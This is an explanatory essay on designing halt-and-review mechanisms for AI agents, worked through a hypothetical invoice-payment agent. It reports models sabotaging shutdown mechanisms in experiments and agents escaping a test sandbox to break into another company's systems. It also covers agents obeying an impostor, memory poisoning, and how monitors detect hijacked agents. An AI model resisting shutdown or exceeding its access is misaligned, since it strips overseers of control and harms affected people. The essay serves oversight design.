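# Stop-and-review mechanisms for deployed AI systems: how to design them and how they are abused

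## What a stop-and-review mechanism is and how it can fail

A stop-and-review mechanism is the set of rules and technical controls by which an overseer halts an AI system or holds its actions, reviews the situation and decides what happens next. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) traces legal powers to stop dangerous machinery back to the nineteenth century. In 1893, for example, the United States Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control the train's speed.

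AI systems raise the problem again because many of them now take actions as well as produce text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a file system or a bank's payment service, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. If an agent with access to the bank gets an account number wrong, it may send the money before anyone notices, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer may catch the same mistake before acting on it.

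### The parts of the mechanism

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares each one with the purchase order and the delivery note, and instructs the bank to pay. The software firm that supplies the agent is the *provider*, and the company that uses it is the *deployer*.

An invoice from a long-standing supplier arrives with a new bank account on it. Under the company's rules, a clerk must telephone the supplier before the company pays an account it has never paid before. This wait is a *hold*, which keeps one proposed action back until a reviewer approves or rejects it, while the agent carries on with the other invoices. The unfamiliar account number is the *trigger*, the signal or finding that starts a hold or a halt.

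The clerk telephones the supplier and learns that it has not changed its bank. She then looks through the morning's work and finds that the rule failed to hold four payments to other new accounts. Because the problem affects more than one invoice, the finance director withdraws the agent's access to the bank. This is a *halt*, which stops all or part of a system that is already running. An *overseer* is any person or body entitled to order a halt or decide a review. The clerk and the director are both overseers, and a bank, a regulator or a court can be one too.

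After the company withdraws the agent's access, some payments may still be in the bank's queue for midnight, and half of a batch may have already gone out. The company reaches a *safe state* only when neither the agent nor its unfinished work can do further harm. Here, that means somebody has cancelled or confirmed every queued payment and has a list of those already made. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to bring them to "a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez points out, it does not specify what counts as a safe state.

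Meanwhile, two clerks pay the urgent bills by hand. Their work is the *fallback*, the process or older system that takes over during a halt. Before the agent runs again, the director wants the provider to explain why the rule failed, and wants to see the repaired agent hold all five doctored invoices in a test. These two requirements are the *restart condition*. A company without one will probably switch the agent back on when the backlog becomes embarrassing, whether or not anyone has found the fault.

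### Controls that resemble a halt

A filter refuses or diverts a single request and leaves the system running. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it used classifiers, which are programs that sort requests, to divert questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model while the service kept running. A filter for the invoice agent might discard any invoice that lacks a purchase order number. Filters can still trigger a stop-and-review mechanism. For example, thirty discarded invoices from one sender in an hour would be a sensible reason for a closer look.

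Approval before release determines whether a system should go into service at all. The reviewer works from test results and has no interrupted work to clean up, such as a half-finished batch of payments. The power to require approval is also legally separate from the power to stop a deployed system, so a government could adopt either one alone. Perez observes that the American executive order on frontier AI of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory clearance of new models, and that it also does not specify who may order a deployed model to stop.

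A pause in training interrupts work on the next model but doesn't affect models already in use, so the invoice agent would keep paying invoices however long the pause lasted. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "pace" automated AI development, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on capability. Perez comments that both proposals address the speed of development but leave unsettled how anyone would stop a system in operation. Developers may also need to stop a system before releasing it, because they run agents during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

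### The missed halt and the needless halt

The red button beside an escalator is one of the simplest stop mechanisms. The danger is visible, nobody needs permission to press the button, and pressing it usually makes the riders safer. Perez takes it as his base case because even this button can fail in two opposite ways. A *missed halt* occurs when a hazard calls for a halt and none happens. A *needless halt* is one that somebody orders, by mistake or on purpose, when no hazard justifies it.

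Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, on Boston's transit network. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), a news report that draws on NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Two briefly tried to help, but none pressed the stop button. An inspector had been on duty at the station since 4:45 and was working through the opening tasks. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

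Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. The trade magazine Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* puts the first emergency call at roughly 18 minutes after the fall, whereas Infobae reports that nobody had yet reached the emergency services when the employee arrived. In both accounts, a long time passed when pushing the stop button would have stopped the escalator.

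McCluskey's family blamed the passers-by's indifference and the transit authority's slow response. Indifference may be part of the explanation, but it does not account for the two people who pulled at him and then moved on without pressing the button. Perez also cites research on public conflicts caught on camera, in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. Training and a clear duty to act do not solve the problem either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

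The transit authority in Washington worried about the opposite failure, people pressing the stop button as a prank. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw people off their feet, whereas the "glide stop" that operators used for ordinary halts brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches. Because a prank could hurt someone, the authority at first didn't publicise the emergency buttons, to avoid giving pranksters ideas. The Washington Post reported in 1989 that the authority ordered prominent signs after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. The fear of pranks was reasonable, but the lack of publicity also hid the buttons from people who might need them to help someone.

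There are better ways to discourage misuse. By January 2013 WMATA, the Washington authority, was telling riders in *Elevators and Escalators* where to find the buttons and that pressing one would sound an alarm. Its signs also warned against misuse. An alarm doesn't hinder a rescuer, and it draws attention that a prankster would presumably rather avoid. London relies on a fine for anyone who sets off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Such a fine may be hard to enforce because, as Perez notes, where everyone present can press the button, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did.

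After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On July 31, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person just ahead pressed the button, and the rider survived with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez says the escalator stopped within about two minutes. The authority publicly praised the person who pressed the button and repeated that any member of the public may do the same, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026).

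Two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked. In the second, somebody was within reach of the button, and video of the first had been in the news since May, which may have taught people more than any poster. Still, the known differences between the accidents are in where people stood and what they knew, not in the button. *Escalator Safety* (2026), from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, similarly advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

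Both failures can happen with the invoice agent too. If the director halts it needlessly, suppliers are paid late and one of them may hold back a delivery. If she fails to halt it when she should, the money goes to a thief. Many measures against one failure make the other more likely. For example, letting every clerk stop the agent will catch more fraud but also interrupt more honest payments.

Calling a halt "needless" describes the hazard and does not criticise the person who ordered it. A clerk who stops the agent on good evidence that later turns out to be wrong has ordered a needless halt but done her job properly. London's phrase "reasonable cause" covers her case. A company that reprimands clerks for every needless halt will soon have fewer necessary halts as well.

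The two errors also come to light at different speeds. Suppliers left unpaid by a mistaken halt complain the same day, while a fraudulent payment that should have been halted may surface at the annual audit or never. A company that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to make halting harder than it should be. Most recorded AI incidents involved no halt.

### The questions a design has to answer

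Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that the task is to build a reliable device. He sees stopping as an institutional practice, with a device as only one part of it. He breaks the practice down into four questions.

*What can be stopped?* Perez calls this the question of technical affordances, which covers where a stop can act, how fast, and what damage the stop itself may do. An escalator has one machine to stop. The invoice agent has two parts, a language model that only produces text and a separate program that turns that text into a payment. The program is conventional software, so somebody can revoke its password or cut its connection to the bank whatever the model produces next, but neither step can recover money that has already left.

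*Interruption authority* covers who may stop the system, including the right to act over someone else's objection, and how a stop can be contested. Everyone at the escalator has this authority. Perez imagines a harder case, in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. Authority over the invoice agent is split. The bank can refuse its payments but cannot prevent it from emailing suppliers, and the provider may be able to shut down the model but not recall any transfers.

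*What evidence suffices?* Perez uses the term "epistemic triggers" for this. A man caught in the steps is clearly enough evidence. One changed account number probably justifies a hold rather than a halt, and five in a morning justify more. An agent that drifts from its task in small steps is harder to judge, because each step looks sensible and none gives anyone a reason to intervene.

Perez uses the term epistemic standing for the question of whose knowledge counts, which is easy to confuse with authority. A warehouse worker may know that the goods on an invoice never arrived. She has no right to halt the agent, and the company need not give her one, but it must decide whether anyone has to listen when she reports the missing goods. The issue hardly arises at the escalator, because a layperson can see everything there is to know.

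How long a halt lasts is a separate question. Perez criticises existing AI rules for neglecting the conditions of reopening, but he does not make duration one of his four dimensions. Duration hardly matters for an escalator, but each extra day adds to the invoice agent's backlog. A halt with no end date and no restart condition amounts to a ban, even though nobody had to justify imposing one.

The other is what happens when someone abuses the mechanism. Perez treats wrongful stops mainly as a question of how to contest them and who is liable. Abuse deserves more attention than that because someone who wants to do damage, unlike someone who halts a system by mistake, will pick the day when a halt hurts most and supply whatever evidence the rules require.

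Outsiders, such as criminals or competitors, have no authority to order a halt but may be able to fake the signals that trigger one. Insiders and technology suppliers, including the provider, control some part of the system and can use that control to stall work they dislike or to extract better terms. Governments can compel a halt by law and may cite a hazard that is not their real reason for ordering it.

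## Choosing what to stop and bringing it safely to rest

What a halt stops depends on where in the system the overseer applies it. A deployed agent usually runs on the computers of several companies. The model behind the invoice agent may run in its developer's data centre, while the program that makes the payments runs on a rented server and the bank holds the money.

### Where to halt an agent

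Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent, from the model down to the electricity supply, and stresses that none of them stops everything. The table adapts his list to the choices a deployer faces. The speeds are rough because they depend on how each service is built.

| Place | Who controls it | How fast a halt takes effect | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company that hosts the model | Within seconds for new requests | The program, with any instructions it has already received |
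| Program that runs the model | The deployer | Within seconds, unless the server restarts it | Requests already sent to other services |
| Credentials | The deployer and the service that issued them | At the next request, or when the current session expires | Payments the bank has already accepted, and access through other credentials |
| Tools | The deployer and the tool's owner | At the next attempt to use the tool | The agent's other tools |
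| Cloud account | The deployer and the cloud company | Within minutes | Copies running elsewhere, and changes already made in outside systems |
| Chips | The data centre, through the power supply | At once if it cuts the power | Copies on other chips, and changes already made in outside systems |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account. Withdrawing them is usually the best first step in stopping the invoice agent, because without them it cannot pay anyone. This may not work immediately, because many services check a password once and then issue a temporary pass that lasts, say, an hour, and withdrawing the password does not always cancel the pass. The finance director should find out in advance how her bank handles this.

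Ending the program may not keep it stopped, because engineers often set servers to restart a crashed program automatically. Someone who ends the invoice program may find it running again a few seconds later, even though the model has done nothing wrong. If only a single tool is cut off, the program may retry, use a substitute or reroute the task, as Perez points out. An agent that loses its connection to the bank but keeps its email account might ask a clerk to make the payment.

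Cloud companies matter most when nobody else can shut a model down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that most large AI deployments run on clusters owned by cloud companies, which could help identify who deployed a harmful model and shut it down. This would be useful for a model whose files anyone can download, since its developer cannot control the copies. It may be slow, however, because investigators must first trace the incident to the right host.

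Stopping a system through its hardware is the least selective option. Cutting the power to a data centre also stops other customers' work and may corrupt logs that investigators need. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews a licence. Perez observes that this would reverse the usual default, because the system would stop unless somebody acted to keep it running. Such a licence would not help much in an emergency if it had a week left to run.

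When many agents work together, operators can also intervene by closing the channel the agents use to communicate. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing the store would have made it harder for all the agents to coordinate, while shutting down one out of hundreds would presumably have achieved little.

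A company can measure in advance how quickly it can roll back a system or turn off features. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would do both, and how long each change takes to reach every endpoint. Such preparation seems rare. Among the incidents Perez analysed where a halt was possible but nobody had provided for one, those involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, rather than a person with the authority to use them.

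### Why the agent must not control its own halt

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. This often works, but the instruction is only one of the model's inputs, and others may outweigh it. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task that a shutdown mechanism would keep them from finishing. In more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and takes priority over a user's message.

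These results show that resistance can happen but don't measure how common it is. The tasks were artificial, and models often detect that they are in a test. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it measured.

Better training may not solve the problem either. Suppose a designer scores every outcome and wants disobeying a shutdown command to count as worse than any amount of successful work. A large enough reward for the task can outweigh any finite penalty, and a smaller reward can do so if the penalty is unlikely enough. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot represent this rule, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They propose ranking the stop command above every other objective, so that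 the agent compares rewards only among the options that obey it. Even then, the design relies on the surrounding infrastructure to reach a safe state.

An agent that obeys every request to stop is also unsafe. In one case Perez cites, a stranger adopted the display name of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent did not check who he was before erasing its files, handing over its administrator rights and shutting down.

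Perez concludes that a halt must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. A recital of the EU's AI Act also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The invoice agent's account should therefore not be able to create credentials, change the restart settings or edit the logs. The director should also be able to revoke the agent's access from her own account.

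One way to check a control is to imagine that the model produces the worst possible output at the moment of the halt. A bank could still refuse a payment, but a line in the agent's instructions telling it to stop on request might not work. The controls also need protection from attackers, who may target the shutdown layer.

### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or drops to rest. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to rest under control and only then loses power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so the machine can hold its position or restart quickly.

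The nearest software equivalent of power is the ability to act on other systems. A category 0 stop revokes the agent's credentials and ends its program without warning. A category 1 stop refuses new tasks, finishes or reverses the steps in progress, saves a record and then revokes the credentials. A category 2 stop pauses the program but leaves it loaded and logged in.

An immediate cut makes sense when every further second may do harm, such as when a thief controls the agent, but it is dangerous when the running process is containing a hazard. In a chemical plant, as Perez explains, an abrupt halt may release heat and pressure that the process was holding in, so operators shut the plant down in a planned order. Before choosing a category 0 stop for an agent, the deployer should therefore ask what useful work the agent is doing, including work nobody assigned to it as a safety task.

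During a controlled stop of an AI agent, conventional code should carry out the remaining steps, because the model may be the part that has gone wrong. Asking a manipulated model to sort out its own payments would give it more time to do damage.

Process plants also commonly design their safety systems so that losing power or a signal moves the plant towards a safe state. A software designer can copy this by giving the agent permission to make payments that expires every few minutes unless a separate monitor renews it. If the monitor crashes, payments stop. Some of these halts will be needless, so the design suits payments better than, for example, a hospital's alarm system.

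### Measures short of a full shutdown

A halt can be limited to certain users, functions or uses. O'Brien and colleagues describe twenty "deployment corrections", ranging from limits on particular users to destroying the model. They wrote in 2023 for developers who offer models through an online service and keep control of access. Some of the measures reflect the models of that time, but the overall scheme still works.

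The mildest measures restrict who can use the system, by blocking particular users or admitting only approved ones. Others limit how much it can be used, for example by capping the number of prompts, calls to outside software or users. A cap of ten payments an hour would limit how much money the invoice agent could lose before somebody noticed a fault, but it would not help the agent tell good invoices from bad ones.

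A developer can also remove capabilities. It can filter dangerous outputs, reduce how much text the model can handle at once, prevent users from retraining it, or limit its autonomy so that it answers questions but does not carry out tasks. The developer can also restrict the model's use by banning high-stakes applications, offering a narrower, specialised version, or limiting its access to tools. The invoice agent, for example, could still match invoices with delivery notes but not pay them.

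Full shutdown comes last and can vary in severity. The developer may withdraw the model from the market, disconnect the computers that run it, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review approves it. Destroying a model or its data is a poor emergency measure because investigators may need them to find the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes a similar range of measures but would require developers to preserve the model and its records.

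Developers can combine these measures, and hypothetical cases in O'Brien and colleagues show the benefits and limits of doing so. In one case, a developer responds to misuse by capping prompts per hour but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In another, the developer rejects a similar exemption because attackers could break into the approved accounts. Exempt customers also remain exposed to the hazard that prompted the halt. In a third case, the developer keeps the service open for essential customers, and about 15% of their requests continue to produce unrelated answers until the whole model goes offline.

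Shutting down a system also becomes more disruptive as more people rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. Once other companies have built products on a model, withdrawing it may break those products and send customers to a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to delay.

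Later guidance covers more of the system around the model. The Coalition for Secure AI is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. The containment steps in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) include disabling tools, returning to an earlier model, isolating systems, revoking leaked keys and adding human review. The coalition's introduction to the framework, *Defending AI Systems* (2025), argues that traditional incident-response plans were not designed for agents with growing autonomy.

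The framework also has sample procedures for attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory or in the documents it consults. These are needed because restoring an earlier model leaves the agent's memory unchanged. For example, a forged email might leave a note in the invoice agent's memory that a supplier has changed banks. The older model will read the same note and may make the same payment, so the company also has to roll back or clean the memory.

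The software-security organisation OWASP notes another difference in its July 2025 guide, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Generative AI's output is partly random, and it takes instructions in ordinary language. The same doctored invoice may therefore cause a wrong payment on one attempt and not on the next. If the agent handles it correctly once after a rollback, the director still doesn't know whether the rollback removed the fault.

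### What a halt leaves behind

On July 5, 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil, and the town of Lac-Mégantic lay just over seven miles down the line. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without help from the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

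Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brakes, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town about 15 minutes later, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the engine was a reasonable response to the fire, but it also removed something that was holding the train still. Perez relates that regulators responded by addressing how to secure a train after it has stopped. Transport Canada, for example, prohibited railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

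Something similar can happen with software. Suppose the invoice program sends the bank a list every evening of disputed payments to leave out of the midnight run. If the director shuts the program down at four in the afternoon, the bank never gets the list and pays the disputed invoices. The company would have done better to have the bank hold disputed payments until somebody released them, because that arrangement, like a properly applied hand brake, doesn't need anything to keep running.

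### Halting the invoice agent with 48 payments in progress

The following figures are invented. At four in the afternoon, the director learns that the rule for new bank accounts has failed, and she halts the agent. Forty payments are queued at the bank for midnight. The agent has sent another six, but the bank has not yet confirmed receiving them. For the last two, the agent has marked the invoices as paid in the company's accounts but has not yet sent the instructions to the bank.

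| Kind of stop | 40 queued | 6 sent but unconfirmed | 2 half-entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: revoke access and end the program at once | Go out at midnight unless someone stops them at the bank | Remain unknown until someone asks the bank | Remain marked as paid |
| Category 1: wind down, then revoke access | Shutdown code asks the bank to suspend them | Shutdown code waits ten minutes for replies | Shutdown code removes the false entries |
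| Category 2: pause and stay logged in | Go out at midnight unless someone stops them at the bank | Program records the replies as they arrive | Remain marked as paid until the program resumes |

The category 0 stop prevents new payments fastest but leaves the most work for people. Somebody with a separate login has to suspend the queue before midnight, because the agent's login no longer works. A clerk has to ask the bank about each of the six unconfirmed payments. If she assumes they failed and pays them again, some suppliers may be paid twice, and if she assumes they succeeded, some may receive nothing. The two half-entered invoices are easy to miss because the accounts show nothing left to pay.

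In the category 1 stop, suppose the bank confirms five of the six payments within ten minutes. The clerk then has one payment to investigate instead of six, and the queue is already suspended. However, the program can reach the bank for those ten extra minutes. If the bank offers a login that can check and suspend payments but not make them, the shutdown code should switch to it before doing anything else, so that the company gets an orderly stop without the program still being able to pay.

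The category 2 stop suits a question that the director expects to settle within an hour, because the program keeps its place and can continue immediately if the alarm proves false. But the pause does not stop the bank from sending the forty payments at midnight if the question takes longer than expected. If anyone resumes the program, or a software error does, the program can also make payments again.

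The director should choose category 0 if she suspects a thief has the agent's login, and call the bank right after. Category 1 is better for a faulty rule with no sign of an intruder. In either case, the company reaches a safe state only when someone has accounted for all 48 payments.

Her task would be much harder if the bank paid instantly. Perez recommends that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for actions such as transfers and deletions, where the possible harm justifies it. The midnight queue already creates such a delay, which gives the clerks eight hours to act.

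### What the fallback has to do

The two clerks who take over from the agent need a rule for which invoices to pay first, such as those that would interrupt a delivery if they were paid late. If the agent normally handles 120 invoices a day and the clerks can manage 30 between them, the backlog grows by 90 a day. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should likewise have to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI-related interruption, rather than restore the normal level.

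The clerks also need their own access to the bank, a current list of unpaid invoices, and a record of payments in progress that the agent cannot edit. They should leave the six unconfirmed payments alone until the bank has answered. However long the queue, they must still telephone suppliers whose account numbers have changed, because skipping that check would give a thief good reason to want the agent halted.

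O'Brien and colleagues suggest several fallbacks for customers who depend on a model, including an earlier model, conventional software and human operators. An earlier model is quick to switch on, but it may share the fault that caused the halt, and it does not help if the same company hosts both models and its whole service goes down. An older model that can handle less text may also fail on long documents. Conventional software can match invoice numbers and amounts reliably, but clerks may have to handle the irregular cases.

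Developers can write fallback requirements into their contracts, but a customer may ignore them or build a backup that does not work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that a company that relies on AI for critical work can suffer substantial damage from an outage as well as from a wrong decision. If no adequate fallback exists, the company should probably not have given the agent that work. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about nuclear launch decisions, where limiting the role of AI may be wiser than planning for its failure.

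### Why a narrow halt limits mistakes and abuse

Suppose that 37 of the 40 queued payments are going to accounts the company has paid before and three are going to new ones. Since the faulty rule concerns new accounts, the director could hold those three and release the rest. If each late payment costs the company £50 in fees and staff time, a needless halt costs £2,000 when it covers the whole queue and £150 when it covers only the three. These figures are also invented, but a narrower halt saves money whenever the overseer can separate the suspicious work from the rest.

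The narrow halt also makes abuse less rewarding. A competitor who fakes an alarm to disrupt the company's supplies would delay three payments instead of forty. An employee who wants to show that the agent is unreliable would cause a small inconvenience rather than a crisis. But someone who wants to delay one particular payment may still succeed, and small halts may be too minor for anyone to notice how often they occur.

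To stop only some of an agent's actions, the company has to build the means beforehand. In this case, the bank or a program in front of it must tell new accounts from familiar ones without relying on the agent. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By contrast, when the federal safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, a software update added alerts and restrictions while the cars stayed on the road.

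A narrow halt won't stop the problem if the overseer has misjudged where it lies. The director may believe that only the rule for new accounts has failed when a thief has been changing the amounts of payments to familiar ones. If she cannot tell how far the problem extends, she should suspend all forty payments and release them in groups as the clerks check them. With eight hours until midnight, most suppliers would still receive their money on time.

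## Deciding what evidence should trigger a halt

An overseer usually has to decide whether to halt a system before anyone knows if the hazard is real. The finance director had firm evidence that a rule had failed. More often she would have only a signal, such as a burst of payments to unfamiliar accounts, which could mean fraud or just a busy morning. She needs a way to decide how strong a signal must be before she acts on it.

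### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, given what the overseer knows so far. Let *H* be the harm that a halt would avert and *C* the cost of halting, both in the same unit, usually money. If she halts, she pays *C* whether or not the hazard is real. If she carries on, she loses *H* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so her average loss is *p* × *H*. Halting is therefore the cheaper choice when

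*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

The threshold is *C*/*H*, the lowest probability at which a halt is justified. *H* includes only harm that a halt can still prevent, so it excludes money that has already left the bank. *C* includes late fees, the wages of the clerks who take over, and any damage the halt causes.

Suppose the director suspects that a £20,000 payment, one of forty in the queue, is going to a thief. (The figures are invented.) Halting the whole queue costs £2,000, so she should do it if she thinks the chance of theft is above 10%. Holding only the three payments to new accounts costs £150, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.75%.

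### How often an alarm is right

The difficult part is estimating *p*. Consider a much larger company whose payment agent runs around the clock, with an automatic monitor that checks it every hour. In this invented example, a hazard occurs in 1 hour in 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the hazardous hours and, by mistake, in 1% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 hours, the results would on average look like this:

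| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous hours | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe hours | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8.3%, are correct. The share is low even though the monitor catches 90% of hazards, because safe hours are so much more common that even a 1% error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a hazard from 0.1% to 8.3%.

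Whether 8.3% is enough to justify a halt depends on how much harm the halt would avert. Suppose a halt costs $40,000. If it would avert $2 million of harm, the threshold is 2% and the company should halt, since ignoring the alarm would cost about $165,000 on average. If it would avert only $400,000, the threshold rises to 10%, and ignoring the alarm would cost less than halting, about $33,000 on average.

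Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that try to recognise when an attacker has taken control of an agent. Given one attacked run and one harmless run, one detector could pick out the attacked run about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was low enough to catch about 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Another detector was correct in 24% of its alerts at the 2% attack rate, but it caught only 68% of the attacks.

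Developers can easily overlook this because their tests often contain far more failures than real use does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), between 97% and 99% of a detector's flags were right, but 87% of the test runs had failed. The paper acknowledges that no real deployment fails so often, and recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle.

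That limit is practical, but it gives little guidance on how many missed hazards a company should accept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets out two more formal methods. A company can set a maximum rate of false alarms and catch as many hazards as possible within it, or it can assign a value to catching a hazard and a penalty to each false alarm, then find the threshold that best balances them. A maximum rate is easier to use because nobody has to put a value on *H*, but the rate chosen may be far too high for the kind of halt the alarms trigger.

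*RESCUE* (2026) shows how false alarms can outweigh the benefit of halting AI models that control robots. When its detector predicted that a robot would fail, the robot stopped and started again. In one setting, this reduced the cost of completing tasks only if the false alarm rate stayed below 0.45%. The actual rate was 7.04%, so the alarms increased the cost. Even a detector that caught every failure at the very first step would have needed a false alarm rate below about 2%. However, the calculation covers only the cost of completing the task, and a robot that might injure someone would justify many more interruptions.

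### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares halting now with never halting, but the overseer can often wait briefly and learn more. Suppose an engineer at the larger company can spend ten minutes and $500 to find out whether an alarm is real, and 5% of the harm would occur in that time. With $2 million at stake, a real hazard would cost $100,000 in harm plus $40,000 for the halt. Since the alarm is right only 8.3% of the time, checking first costs about $12,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for halting immediately. With $400,000 at stake, checking first costs about $5,500 on average, compared with $33,000 for ignoring the alarm.

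So a quick check is better in both cases, even the one where the rule favoured a halt. But how fast the harm grows matters as much as how large it may become. If a thief could take the full $2 million within those ten minutes, the company should halt first and investigate afterwards.

The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $2 million should halt at a probability below 2%, because it wouldn't survive the loss to benefit from the average. When lives are at risk, putting a figure on *H* is partly a moral judgment. Halting early also keeps options open, since the company can restart an agent but cannot recall a leaked medical record. This argument is weaker where a halt can do lasting damage, as in a hospital.

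Very large values of *H* create another problem. If someone claims that an agent might cause a trillion dollars of damage, a $40,000 halt pays for itself even if the probability of that damage is only 1 in 25 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so anyone who wants a halt could get one by imagining a large enough disaster. A company can guard against this by setting a minimum standard of evidence in advance, such as a repeatable test that shows the failure.

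More ordinary estimates can be wrong too. If hazards at the larger company occur in 1 hour in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000, an alarm is right about 15% of the time. If they occur in 1 hour in 2,000, it is right about 4% of the time. With $2 million at stake, the company should act on the alarm in either case. With $400,000 at stake, whether it should act depends on where in this range the true rate falls, so it would be better to improve the estimate than to argue about the exact threshold.

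Improving it takes time because hazards are rare. If the true rate is 1 hour in 1,000, the company has a 37% chance of seeing no hazard in the first six weeks. People can also disagree about both *p* and *H* given the same evidence, as Perez reports the American government and Anthropic did over Fable 5.

The estimates also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations record how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and recalibrate their thresholds on a regular schedule and after events such as model updates. A new model may make kinds of mistakes that the monitor has not encountered.

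### Voting among monitors

A company can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards by using several monitors. Engineers often use three and act when at least two raise an alarm. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of safe hours and misses 10% of hazards, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Together, the three would raise a false alarm in about 0.03% of safe hours and miss about 2.8% of hazards.

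For the vote to produce a false alarm, either exactly two monitors must be wrong or all three. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The vote misses a hazard when at least two monitors miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Changing the number of votes required gives quite different results:

| Monitors that must agree | False alarms | Missed hazards |
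|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 27% |

At the larger company, two-out-of-three voting would raise the share of correct alarms from 8.3% to about 77%. The company could then halt on an alarm with only $400,000 at stake.

These gains depend on the monitors making errors independently, which they often don't. Suppose half of each monitor's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a corrupted feed of invoices. Each monitor alone is as accurate as before, but the vote now raises false alarms in about 0.5% of safe hours, about 17 times as often as when errors are independent. It also misses 5.8% of hazards, and only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

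Three copies of the same language model reading the same emails would probably make many of the same errors, and an outsider who can fool one copy can fool them all. The company would do better with monitors that use different information. One could read the emails, another compare payments with past amounts, and a third check account numbers against a list the agent cannot edit.

Anthropic measured what happens when two related checks must agree. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's programming agent may act without asking the user. A quick check is set to block anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about whatever the quick check flagged. The system blocks an action only if both checks flag it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this mode has since become standard on several subscription plans.

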